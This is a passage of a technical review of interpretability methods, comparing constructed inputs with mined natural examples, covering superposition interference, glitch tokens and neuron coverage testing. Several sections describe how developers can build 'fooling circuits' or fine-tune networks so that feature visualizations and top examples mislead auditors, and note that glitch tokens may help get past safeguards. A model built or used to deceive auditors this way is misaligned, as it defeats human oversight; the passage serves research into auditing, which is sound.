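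For rarely used mechanisms, it is better to search with little or no fluency penalty at first and measure fluency afterwards. EPO produces prompts at different levels of fluency, which show how much activation remains as the text becomes more natural. A unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess should stay active, since a fluent recipe can meet all three conditions. A unit triggered by random characters would lose its activation as the text became more fluent, because its trigger has no fluent version.

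## Whether constructed inputs use the same mechanisms as natural ones

The fourth premise is that constructed inputs use mechanisms as natural inputs would. For this to hold, the network must activate the target in the same way it does on natural inputs, and the target must then do what it normally does. A search usually measures only the target's activation, so a successful search establishes neither condition. The input's appearance doesn't establish them either, because a strange-looking input can use the mechanism normally and a natural-looking one can activate it by accident.

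### How interference can imitate a feature

Because of superposition, a latent can activate strongly even when its own feature is absent. Suppose a latent measures activations along one direction, and its own feature at strength 1 produces a value of 1.0. The direction also overlaps by 0.1 with each of the directions of 20 other features. If all 20 are active at strength 1 and its own feature is absent, the latent's value is 20 × 0.1 = 2.0, twice what its own feature produces at that strength.

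Ordinary text rarely activates a latent through many small overlaps, because some of its features overlap positively with the latent and others negatively. If each of 20 active features is equally likely to contribute 0.1 or −0.1, the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.45. All 20 contributions are positive only about once in a million times. A search finds such combinations much more easily, because each swap that adds another helpful feature raises the activation by 0.1.

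If a later unit reads the same direction as the latent, it receives the same 2.0 and responds as if the feature were present. The constructed input then triggers the same later computation as a natural one, but it is misleading about what normally triggers that computation. If later layers read a slightly different direction, the latent can be highly active while the network does nothing unusual.

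### Networks built to mislead

Interference is accidental, but a developer could also design a network to make constructed images misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added a "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, an image classifier that researchers often use to study feature visualization. The circuit makes a unit respond to one thing in photographs and another in constructed images.

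In their example, an existing unit F responds to feathers and another, D, responds to donuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for constructed images. The rest of the circuit amounts to

B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = ReLU(B + C),

where k is a large constant. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 5. On a photograph, B is 0 and C is 5, so A outputs 5, just as the feather unit does. On a constructed image, B is 3 and C is 0, so A copies the donut unit. Activation maximization on A therefore produces a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

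E's task is easy because the search starts from random noise and its images clearly differ from photographs at every step. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's constructed image showed what some other unit detects. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace D with a unit whose filter contained any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, and the constructed images then showed that picture.

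Their other attack needs no classifier. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added to each unit's output a term of the form

Δy = ReLU(w·x + b),

with b so negative that Δy was zero on every training image. Constructed images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they cross this threshold, and Δy then dominates the search. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical constructed images, while the network's accuracy did not change at all.

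Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a company could use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though they think this may rarely be a realistic threat. The second attack is also a kind of success for someone looking for rarely used mechanisms, because activation maximization found the added term, a working part of the network that never responds to typical data. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the resulting image as a description of how the unit responds to photographs. Limiting the search to activations that photographs reach should prevent this error, but it wouldn't defeat the fooling circuit, which works at any activation.

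Looking only at natural examples can be misleading too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image classifier, to change which photographs activated its channels most, while a second loss kept its predictions close to the original ones. One version of this attack pushed each channel's activation on its top ten photographs towards zero. When it was applied to every channel in the fifth convolutional layer at once, it replaced nearly all of the top photographs that the paper displays and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Another version raised the activations on 100 photographs from one class, such as goldfish, until they appeared among the top examples for many channels.

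The constructed images hardly changed. For one channel, most of the top photographs were now goldfish, but the constructed image still suggested cats. The channels also kept much of their original behaviour. After the goldfish attack, the rank correlation between each channel's old and new ordering of photographs averaged 0.65, where 1 means no change. In such cases the constructed image may be a better guide to the channel than its top photographs. Nanfack and colleagues note that they didn't try to alter the constructed images, so the result doesn't show that constructed images are harder to manipulate.

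Each team's attack changed either the constructed images or the top photographs and left the other mostly intact, so comparing the two would expose it. A developer who knew about this check could try to change both.

### Processing paths in an ordinary network

Most networks contain no fooling circuit, but constructed images may still activate different units than natural images do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified Inception-V1, using the method of Olah and colleagues to construct an image for each output class. They chose output units because we know what each one is supposed to detect. If the network processes the image constructed for "cat" as it does a photograph of a cat, both should activate similar units in the layers before the output.

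At each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between two images' activations, which compares the order of the layer's units when ranked by activation. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity of photographs from the same class and 0 was the average for photographs from different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, constructed images scored about 0 when compared with photographs of their own class, so a constructed cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Other measures, including cosine similarity, gave the same results.

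Differences in the earliest layers matter little, since those layers respond to colours, edges and textures. Differences in the middle layers are more of a concern because those layers include detectors for parts of objects. The rise in similarity towards the last layers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the search maximizes the final output and different mechanisms can produce a high output.

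The experiment is good evidence that the network as a whole processes constructed images differently. It is weaker evidence that the network recognizes the cat in them differently, because the correlation includes every unit in a layer. Suppose a constructed image activates all the usual cat detectors but also has unnatural textures throughout. The cat detectors would raise its correlation with photographs of cats and the texture units would lower it, so the correlation could be near zero. A better comparison would include only the units that contribute to the class.

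*Feature Accentuation* (2024) also compares circuits and finds that conventional feature visualizations use very different ones from natural images. The paper's own method produces images that use the natural circuits. For output classes, these images follow the class's typical circuit more closely than natural images do. The method explains what a unit responds to in a given natural image, so it stays much closer to natural inputs than a search that starts from noise. It may be harder to apply when no available image comes close to activating the mechanism.

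The method of Görgün and colleagues matches the distribution of activations in earlier layers to the one photographs produce, so it should also do well on a comparison of activations. But a good score would be weaker evidence for this method, because it optimizes something close to what the comparison measures. Geirhos and colleagues treat their comparison as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

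### What a unit's maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from maximally activating images. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1. They then consider an observer who knows which images produce the lowest and highest outputs, knows those outputs, and must predict f(x) for other images.

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest outputs gives an error of at most

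(f_max − f_min)/2.

The main theorem is that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error if we know only that f is a neural network, even a trained one. For every such function and every rule, there is another function of the same kind, with the same extremes, on which the rule's largest error is at least this big.

Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, and both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01. A rule that predicts the output at x = 0.5 from these extremes alone has to make the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

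Geirhos and colleagues then ask whether additional knowledge about f would help, or whether an easier task would be possible.

| What is known about f besides its extremes | Can one reliably predict f(x)? | Can one reliably tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
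| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is linear in two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

Even for a linear unit with several inputs, the input pattern that maximizes the output shows only the sign of each weight, not the weights' relative sizes. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, the output is highest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0.

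The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and real units may behave more regularly than the functions in the proof. It also assumes that the person has only two images per unit. Several varied images, or a scan of ordinary data, would give more information. The theorem limits what a constructed image reveals about a unit's response to other images, but it doesn't limit a search's ability to activate the unit.

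### Whether constructed images help people

Constructed images help people predict what a unit responds to, but photographs usually help at least as much. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that activated part of Inception-V1 most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with constructed images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with neither. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

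This experiment had ten participants, and a second had 23. In the second, the gap was wider when people saw nine images of each kind, at 72% for constructed images and 91% for photographs. Participants familiar with convolutional networks did not do significantly better than others. The choice was fairly easy in both experiments, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations.

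Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. People saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch over a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the unit more. Accuracy was about 68% when the reference images were constructed, 66–67% with alternatives including photographs, a mixture of constructed images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and 60% with no reference images. Across the whole project, 323 online participants completed more than 12,000 trials.

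Photographs that strongly activate a rarely used mechanism may not exist, so it matters more whether constructed images help more than having no reference images than whether they help more than photographs. In both studies, constructed images were better than no reference images. However, every unit tested had photographs that activated it strongly, so the results may not carry over to units without them.

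How well a constructed image helps people understand a unit is also separate from whether it activates the unit through the same mechanism as a photograph. Suppose an image constructed for a unit is covered in dogs' faces, and people correctly guess that the unit prefers photographs of dogs. The unit could still be responding to fine texture in the constructed image and to the shape of the head in photographs. Another image might activate a unit through exactly the same parts of the network as a photograph, but contain a pattern that people can't recognize, so it wouldn't help them.

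The advantage of photographs may reflect only people's familiarity with them, so Borowski and colleagues' results are little evidence against the fourth premise. The small benefit that Zimmermann and colleagues found is also little evidence for it. The second study used patches to change the photograph and measured the effect on the unit, but it didn't change the network.

### Machine-made and natural prompts

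In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared how two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, process three kinds of prompt for recalling facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. People wrote the first kind, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". AutoPrompt produced the second by swapping tokens, which gave prompts such as "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". The third kind consisted of five optimized vectors that didn't correspond to tokens. The larger model's average accuracy was 28.8% with the human prompts, 46.1% with the AutoPrompt prompts and 58.0% with the vectors.

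Kervadec and colleagues then measured the overlap between the feed-forward units that two prompts activated, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind had an average overlap of 33 to 66, depending on the kind and the model, while prompts of different kinds had an overlap of 13 to 26. In the larger model, pairs of human prompts with more overlap also gave the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.60. For pairs of one human prompt and one token prompt, the correlation was 0.13.

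Kervadec and colleagues also looked for words associated with the units typical of each kind of prompt. The units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while those typical of the vectors responded to punctuation, unusual characters and fragments of code. Token prompts were in between. They tentatively suggest that training left the models with separate pathways for unnatural input.

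Some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the prompts. Prompts of the same kind resemble one another as text, and within each kind, more similar prompts activated more of the same units. In the larger model, the correlation between prompt similarity and shared units ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. Two natural prompts with very different wording might therefore also share fewer units. The analysis of typical units covers only six for human prompts and four for token prompts in the larger model. Kervadec and colleagues chose units whose gradients suggested a large influence on the output, but they didn't remove any to check.

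All three researchers later contributed to *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which found more similarities. The team took passages from Wikipedia and searched for ten-token prompts that made a model continue with exactly the same words. For the open model Pythia-6.9B, this produced 208 pairs of natural and constructed prompts. The team then deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in both kinds of prompt.

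In 73% of the constructed prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. The same was true of over 99% of natural prompts, from which an average of 61% of the tokens could be deleted. In both kinds, the last token mattered most. Constructed prompts mostly contained pairs of neighbouring tokens that never occur together in the Pile, but the transition from the last token to the continuation was about as common as in natural text. Shuffling the tokens almost always ruined the continuation for both kinds.

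Many of the remaining tokens worked as keywords. For the continuation "attack the body's own tissues", the constructed prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies". Some tokens could be replaced only by related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland", while others had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Replacements sometimes changed the continuation predictably. When the researchers changed "mushrooms" to "face" in one garbled prompt, the continuation was about the colour of the face instead of the colour of the mushroom.

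Constructed prompts therefore seem to convey at least some of their meaning through their words, in the ordinary way. But deleting tokens tests which parts of the input matter, not which parts of the network process them. A network could depend equally on the last token of two prompts and still use different units to continue each one. Melamed and colleagues found that such pairs diverge in the middle layers of instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with this. The two studies also used different models and kinds of search, so they don't directly contradict each other.

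Pruning tokens that don't affect the target would be useful before studying any constructed prompt. These tokens still activate features of their own, so removing them makes it easier to see which features the target's activation depends on.

### Whether an internal target guarantees specificity

The searches for these prompts targeted particular outputs. Cardoso and colleagues argue that targeting a latent instead specifies a location inside the network and so achieves "mechanistic specificity by construction". Targeting a latent does specify the location, but not how the network activates it. In the interference example, the search activates the right latent with an input that lacks the latent's feature. In the fooling circuit, the search targets unit A but activates it through B, which photographs never use.

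Cardoso and colleagues also count it as an advantage that a constructed input causes the activation, whereas patterns in a dataset may only coincide with it. This helps separate features that usually occur together. But the cause of a high activation in a constructed input may differ from the cause in natural text.

They acknowledge that latents can interfere with one another, especially in prompts that produce low activations. Their human ratings fit this explanation, because activation predicted interpretability less reliably at lower levels. A high activation ratio is therefore less likely to result from interference, since unrelated features would have to activate the latent more strongly than any natural example does. This argument is weaker for rare latents, whose dataset maximum is easier to exceed, and it doesn't apply when there are no natural examples, because the ratio can't be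 calculated.

### A removal test

A more decisive test would remove the parts of the network that a constructed input uses and check whether the natural behaviour also disappears. For example, such a test could distinguish two ways of activating the three-condition unit, ReLU(a + b + c − 2). A Welsh recipe that mentions chess meets all three conditions, so the unit outputs 1. A string of gibberish might meet none of them but activate 20 unrelated features that each add 0.15 to the unit's input. These add up to 3, so the unit also outputs 1.

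| Part removed | Output on the recipe | Output on the gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Welsh detector | 0 | 1 |
| Detectors for the 20 unrelated features | 1 | 0 |
| The three-condition unit | 0 | 0 |

Removing earlier parts of the network distinguishes the two inputs. If the gibberish had activated the target unit through the Welsh, recipe and chess detectors, removing any one of them would have eliminated both responses. The unit's activation alone doesn't distinguish the inputs, and neither does removing the unit, since that eliminates both responses.

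In a real network, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect natural and constructed inputs that activate the target to a similar degree.
2. Find the earlier parts that each constructed input needs, using a measure of causal importance rather than response.
3. Set aside the parts that nearly all inputs need, since removing them would disrupt almost any behaviour.
4. Remove the remaining parts together and measure the target's activation on the natural inputs.
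5. Remove the same number of other parts, matched for how often the network uses them, as a control.
6. Repeat the test in the other direction, removing the parts that the natural inputs need and measuring the effect on the constructed ones.

The test needs to run in both directions because a constructed input may use only some of the parts that natural inputs use, or all of them plus others. Parts need to be removed together because a network can contain duplicates. The same test can also cover what happens after the target if later parts are removed and the output is measured.

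None of the comparisons described above removed a mechanism found with a constructed input and measured the effect on natural inputs. Geirhos and colleagues and Kervadec and colleagues compared activations, while Rakotonirina and colleagues removed tokens from prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey came closer when they removed the subcomponents responsible for a Python abbreviation. They had found those subcomponents with ordinary code, but the same procedure could start from a constructed prompt.

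The test requires natural inputs that activate the target mechanism, so it is hardest to run on rarely used mechanisms, where constructed inputs would be most useful. Researchers could run it on mechanisms with many natural examples, keeping those examples out of the search, or on a mechanism they had planted themselves. If constructed and natural inputs used the same mechanisms in these cases, that would make the same claim more credible for rarer mechanisms, though a search may rely more on interference when the natural conditions are harder to find.

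An input that fails the test could still be partly useful for training a decomposition. The gibberish makes the three-condition unit fire, so the decomposition has to account for the unit's effect on later layers. But the data would contain no text that meets all three conditions. The decomposition could put the weights that read the 20 unrelated features in one component and those that read Welsh, recipes and chess in another. The first component would then explain why the unit fires on the gibberish, but not why it fires on the recipe.

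## Mining large corpora compared with constructing inputs

If someone could find a natural input that activates a mechanism, that would avoid most doubts about whether the input uses the network normally. The usual method, dataset search, runs the model over a large corpus and keeps the inputs that activate each part most strongly. For a sparse autoencoder, the program keeps a short list for each latent, perhaps the ten passages that have activated it most strongly so far, and replaces the weakest when a new passage activates the latent more strongly. A person or a language model then reads each list and guesses what the latent detects.

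### How much text a rare mechanism requires

If a mechanism activates on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N independent inputs all miss it is about e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when N is ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For a mechanism that activates on one token in a billion, a corpus therefore needs about three billion tokens to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. One example seldom reveals a pattern, and a 95% chance of at least ten requires 15.7 billion tokens, which would contain 15.7 examples on average.

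By the same arithmetic, if N independent inputs contain no example, we can be 95% confident that the mechanism's frequency in that kind of text is below 3/N. Thompson and colleagues took their top natural examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. A mechanism that never activated in a sample of that size would probably activate on fewer than six tokens in a billion. The true limit is looser, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A failed attempt to construct an input sets no limit, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum.

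### What each method costs

A single pass over a corpus measures activations for every latent at once, while a constructed input targets only one. Cardoso and colleagues report that each optimization run for Gemma 2 2B took about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU under ideal conditions. If the same GPU can read 10,000 tokens a second with the same model, it could read about 800,000 tokens in the time one run takes.

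| Frequency of the mechanism | Tokens for a 95% chance of one example | GPU time to read them | Inputs a search could construct in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3 million | 5 minutes | About 4 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 3.5 days | 3,750 |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | 9.5 years | 3.75 million |

Constructing inputs takes much less compute than mining a corpus when there are only a few dozen one-in-a-billion targets, even if each needs several attempts. It is impractical for labeling a whole dictionary. At 80 seconds each, the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take 86 years of GPU time.

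Thompson and colleagues' test of 350 random directions in Pythia-12B falls between these cases. Constructing one prompt for each direction, at about 200 seconds per run, would take 19 hours. Scanning 100 million tokens, as they did, would be faster on hardware that processes more than about 1,400 tokens a second.

Unless researchers store the activations, a pass over the corpus covers only the targets they chose beforehand. Cardoso and colleagues argue that dataset search therefore takes too much compute for targets such as circuits or groups of latents, because there are so many possible groups and each new one may require another pass.

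### How top examples can mislead

Dataset search finds inputs that really occur, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date, usually about a historical event. In a sample from novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

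The pattern was clear each time, and other neurons behaved similarly. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or randomly selected sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in activation space had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same as neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the network uses a direction.

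Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each dataset covers only some regions of its activation space. Suppose questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and sentences with dates lie near (3, −5). A neuron that outputs only the first coordinate gives about 3 for both. If a corpus contains only one of these groups, the neuron's top examples will all come from that group, even though the neuron responds about equally to the other.

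They also found that some patterns hold across datasets. They divided each dataset into five groups of sentences by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each group. In any one dataset, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and tokens, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance.

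They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly argues for mixed corpora. Its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

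Sparse autoencoder latents may have this problem less than BERT's neurons do, because the autoencoder is meant to separate meanings that share a neuron. But the top passages for the celebrity latent in ContextBench were similarly misleading.

Constructed inputs have the opposite weakness, since they may never occur in real data. An interpretation supported by both mining and construction is therefore more credible than one supported by either alone.

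### Searching only part of a corpus

Choosing the right part of a corpus can greatly reduce how much text the model has to read. In the example of the unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess, suppose each of the three conditions holds independently in one text in 1,000. If an index lists the Welsh texts, one in a million of them meets the other two conditions, so the model has to read about three million texts instead of three billion. If the index also identifies recipes, about 3,000 texts are enough. The corpus still has to contain three billion texts.

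Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this idea to train sparse autoencoders on narrow subjects. They were responding to Templeton and colleagues, who had observed that a dictionary may need a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A dictionary for a single subject could be much smaller.

For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, a general web corpus. They then used the retrieved text to continue training an existing autoencoder with 16,384 latents.

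They compared three ways of choosing the text. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval searches by meaning. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the seed's. The third method reranks the results by whether training on a passage would reduce the autoencoder's error on the seed.

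Dense retrieval beat keyword search, and reranking its results helped only slightly. All three methods beat further training on the whole corpus. The autoencoder trained with dense retrieval also had latents associated with a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of which are technical terms.

Another test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of similar text, trained specialised autoencoders on it, and used these to find and remove the features related to gender. Accuracy on the worst of four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) was 24.4% originally, 76.0% after removal with general autoencoders and 88.5% with the specialised ones. The specialised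 autoencoders had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones.

Most of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the features: the general autoencoders reached 89.0% and the specialised ones 89.5%. They also relied on labelled biographies from all four groups to choose which features to remove, and someone with a real biased classifier might not have these. The result is good evidence that specialised training finds additional features, but only modest evidence that fixing the classifier requires them.

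Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to reduce the effect of averaging. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i, their tilted loss for N examples is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ)),

where a larger t gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 10. With ordinary averaging, the rare example accounts for 0.1% of the weight in the gradient. With t = 1, it accounts for 89%. In a small test model, a very large t reduced the worst reconstruction errors on rare tokens in exchange for a slightly higher average error. Tilting can't help with examples that are missing from the data, however, so it is useful only once retrieval has found some.

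Targeted parameter decomposition could use the same retrieved text, and some auditing agents (language models that investigate other models) search training data for similar reasons. Searching by meaning works well for mechanisms that respond to subjects such as physics, but poorly for those that respond to form, such as a misspelling or unusual indentation. Keyword search finds a misspelling such as "exmaple" immediately, but the searcher must already suspect that it matters.

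### Glitch tokens

Some unusual inputs are nearly absent from the training text, so searching more of it barely helps. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes tokens that made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied "distribute". Other models responded to such tokens with evasions, insults or unrelated words.

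Rumbelow and Watkins discovered these tokens while developing a method for constructing prompts. They grouped the models' token embeddings into clusters to see whether similar words lay close together, and the same odd tokens kept turning up nearest to the centres of the clusters. Many of them were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The optimized prompts didn't reveal the tokens, although people sometimes credit prompt optimization with the discovery.

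Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT. This left 374 problem tokens. They judged 241 of these to be merely confusing, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty", and about 133 to be truly strange. Testing every input is possible here because there are so few single tokens, whereas there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

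Their tentative explanation was that the text used to build the vocabulary differed from the text used to train the models. A username that appears thousands of times in the vocabulary text can get its own token even if it hardly appears in the training text.

Land and Bartolo (2024) provide much stronger evidence for this in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They find such tokens from the weights, without searching a corpus or optimizing an input. In many models, each training step slightly shrinks every input embedding, and only the tokens in the current batch get updates that counteract the shrinking. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore drifts towards zero, so a short embedding is a sign that the token received little training. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead compare the direction of a token's embedding with the directions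 of embeddings for tokens known to be unused.

Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose developers supplied token counts from its training data. The method's measures tracked token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. They also prompted the model to repeat tokens and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, while testing only the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings confirmed 175. In most of the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

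The mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model also explains differences between models. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and 200 of its 999 most suspicious tokens failed the test. Pythia's vocabulary and training text both came from the Pile, and only 14 of 993 failed. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in the versions of GPT-2 that Land and Bartolo tested.

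Optimization can find these tokens too. *GlitchMiner* (2024) uses gradients to search the vocabulary for tokens that make a model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible. This search exposes behaviour that ordinary text rarely triggers, but the behaviour may not come from a rarely used mechanism.

An embedding that training never adjusted is not a mechanism, because it has not learned to do anything. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space. If two tokens have nearly the same embedding, later layers can barely distinguish them, whatever those layers have learned. This would explain why models often fail to repeat glitch tokens and sometimes repeat a different one instead.

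*GlitchProber* (2024) finds unusual activations in the middle layers when models process glitch tokens, and proposes repairing the output by adjusting the affected neurons. The finding doesn't show whether the model has special machinery for these tokens, because ordinary machinery would also produce unusual activations if it received a vector unlike any it had processed in training.

Training does seem to produce one related mechanism on the output side. Land and Bartolo suggest that models learn a constant direction that lowers the probability of every token that is never the right answer. Models would use this mechanism on nearly every prediction, so it isn't a rarely used one.

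Most glitch tokens therefore look like the result of gaps in training. They still matter for safety because, as Land and Bartolo warn, they may help people get past a model's safeguards. For decomposition, they are a reason not to count every strange response as a newly found mechanism. Adding them to the data would make the decomposition account for responses that training never shaped.

### Combining the two methods

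A constructed input can also serve as a query for finding natural ones:

1. Construct a prompt that activates the target, and delete the tokens that make no difference.
2. Retrieve the passages closest to it in meaning, along with any that share its unusual words.
3. Run the model on those passages and record the target's activation.

The last step takes little compute. A thousand passages of 512 tokens would take about 51 seconds at the speed assumed above, less than the time needed to construct the prompt. If some passages activate the target, researchers have natural examples of a mechanism that a random sample would probably have missed. If none do, the corpus may lack the right text, the retrieval may have failed because the prompt was gibberish, or the prompt may have activated the target through interference.

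The passages could also seed a specialised autoencoder. Muhamed and colleagues say that their method depends on a representative seed, and they suggest generating seeds automatically as future work. A constructed prompt could supply a seed even when nobody knows which subject to look for, though retrieval based on a misleading prompt would return passages on the wrong subject.

The search for an activating input can also start from texts in the corpus. Dataset searches usually record activations after the ReLU, where every text that fails to activate a latent scores zero. The value before the ReLU still distinguishes near misses from unrelated text. For the three-condition unit, it rises with each condition that holds. A million texts would probably include none that meet all three conditions, but about three that meet two. If one of these is a Welsh recipe, adding a mention of chess is enough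 to activate the unit. The optimizer then has much less to change, and most of the text stays natural. In a real network, interference between features would make a ranking by this value less accurate, so researchers might have to try many near misses.

None of the studies described here tested these combinations. EPO-Inpainting comes closest, but it generates natural text around the activating tokens instead of checking whether similar text exists in a corpus.

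Cardoso and colleagues (2026) made the most recent direct comparison of the basic methods. Like ContextBench a year earlier, they measured how strongly each method activates latents for which dataset search has already found examples. This fairly tests which inputs reach higher activations, but it leaves out latents and directions that have no natural examples. A test for rare mechanisms would give both methods the same GPU time and count how many targets each one activates at all.

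## Searching for mechanisms that nobody has located

Activation maximization needs a target, and researchers often pick a latent from a decomposition. A mechanism that is missing from the decomposition has no latent to pick. This makes the case for constructed inputs circular, because the inputs are supposed to reveal mechanisms that the decomposition lacks, but choosing what to search for seems to require a decomposition that already contains them.

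One option is to maximize something that researchers can measure without locating the mechanism. The unit for Welsh recipes that mention chess has its own weights, affects the output when it fires, and produces activations that ordinary text doesn't. Each of these properties suggests a substitute target. The best-studied substitute comes from software engineering.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers judge a set of tests partly by its code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs in at least one test. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code on different numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

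They therefore proposed counting neurons. If N is the set of neurons, T is a set of test inputs and t is a threshold, the neuron coverage of T is

|{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8. Suppose a picture of a face activates four neurons, two of which the car also activated. Together the pictures cover seven neurons, or 7/8, and the eighth is the target of the next search.

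DeepXplore starts from ordinary inputs and changes them by gradient ascent, using several networks trained for the same task. It maximizes

Σ_(k≠j) F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. All the networks put the original input in class c, j is a network chosen at random, and f_n is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network j to disagree with the others, while the last activates the neuron. Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9 and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms then come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the search lowers network j's probability to 0.3 without affecting the other two, they rise to 1.5. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the constructed inputs.

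Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, for tasks including driving and malware detection. Their constructed inputs had 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of randomly chosen ones. One driving network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version.

DeepXplore saves an input, and counts the neurons it activates as covered, only when the networks disagree. If all the networks had learned the same rare mechanism, DeepXplore could activate it without recording the input.

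### Whether higher coverage makes better tests

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues took two standard methods for causing errors with small changes to an image and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across each layer. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better tests.

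| Measure of quality | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the images caused errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images were | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions covered the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

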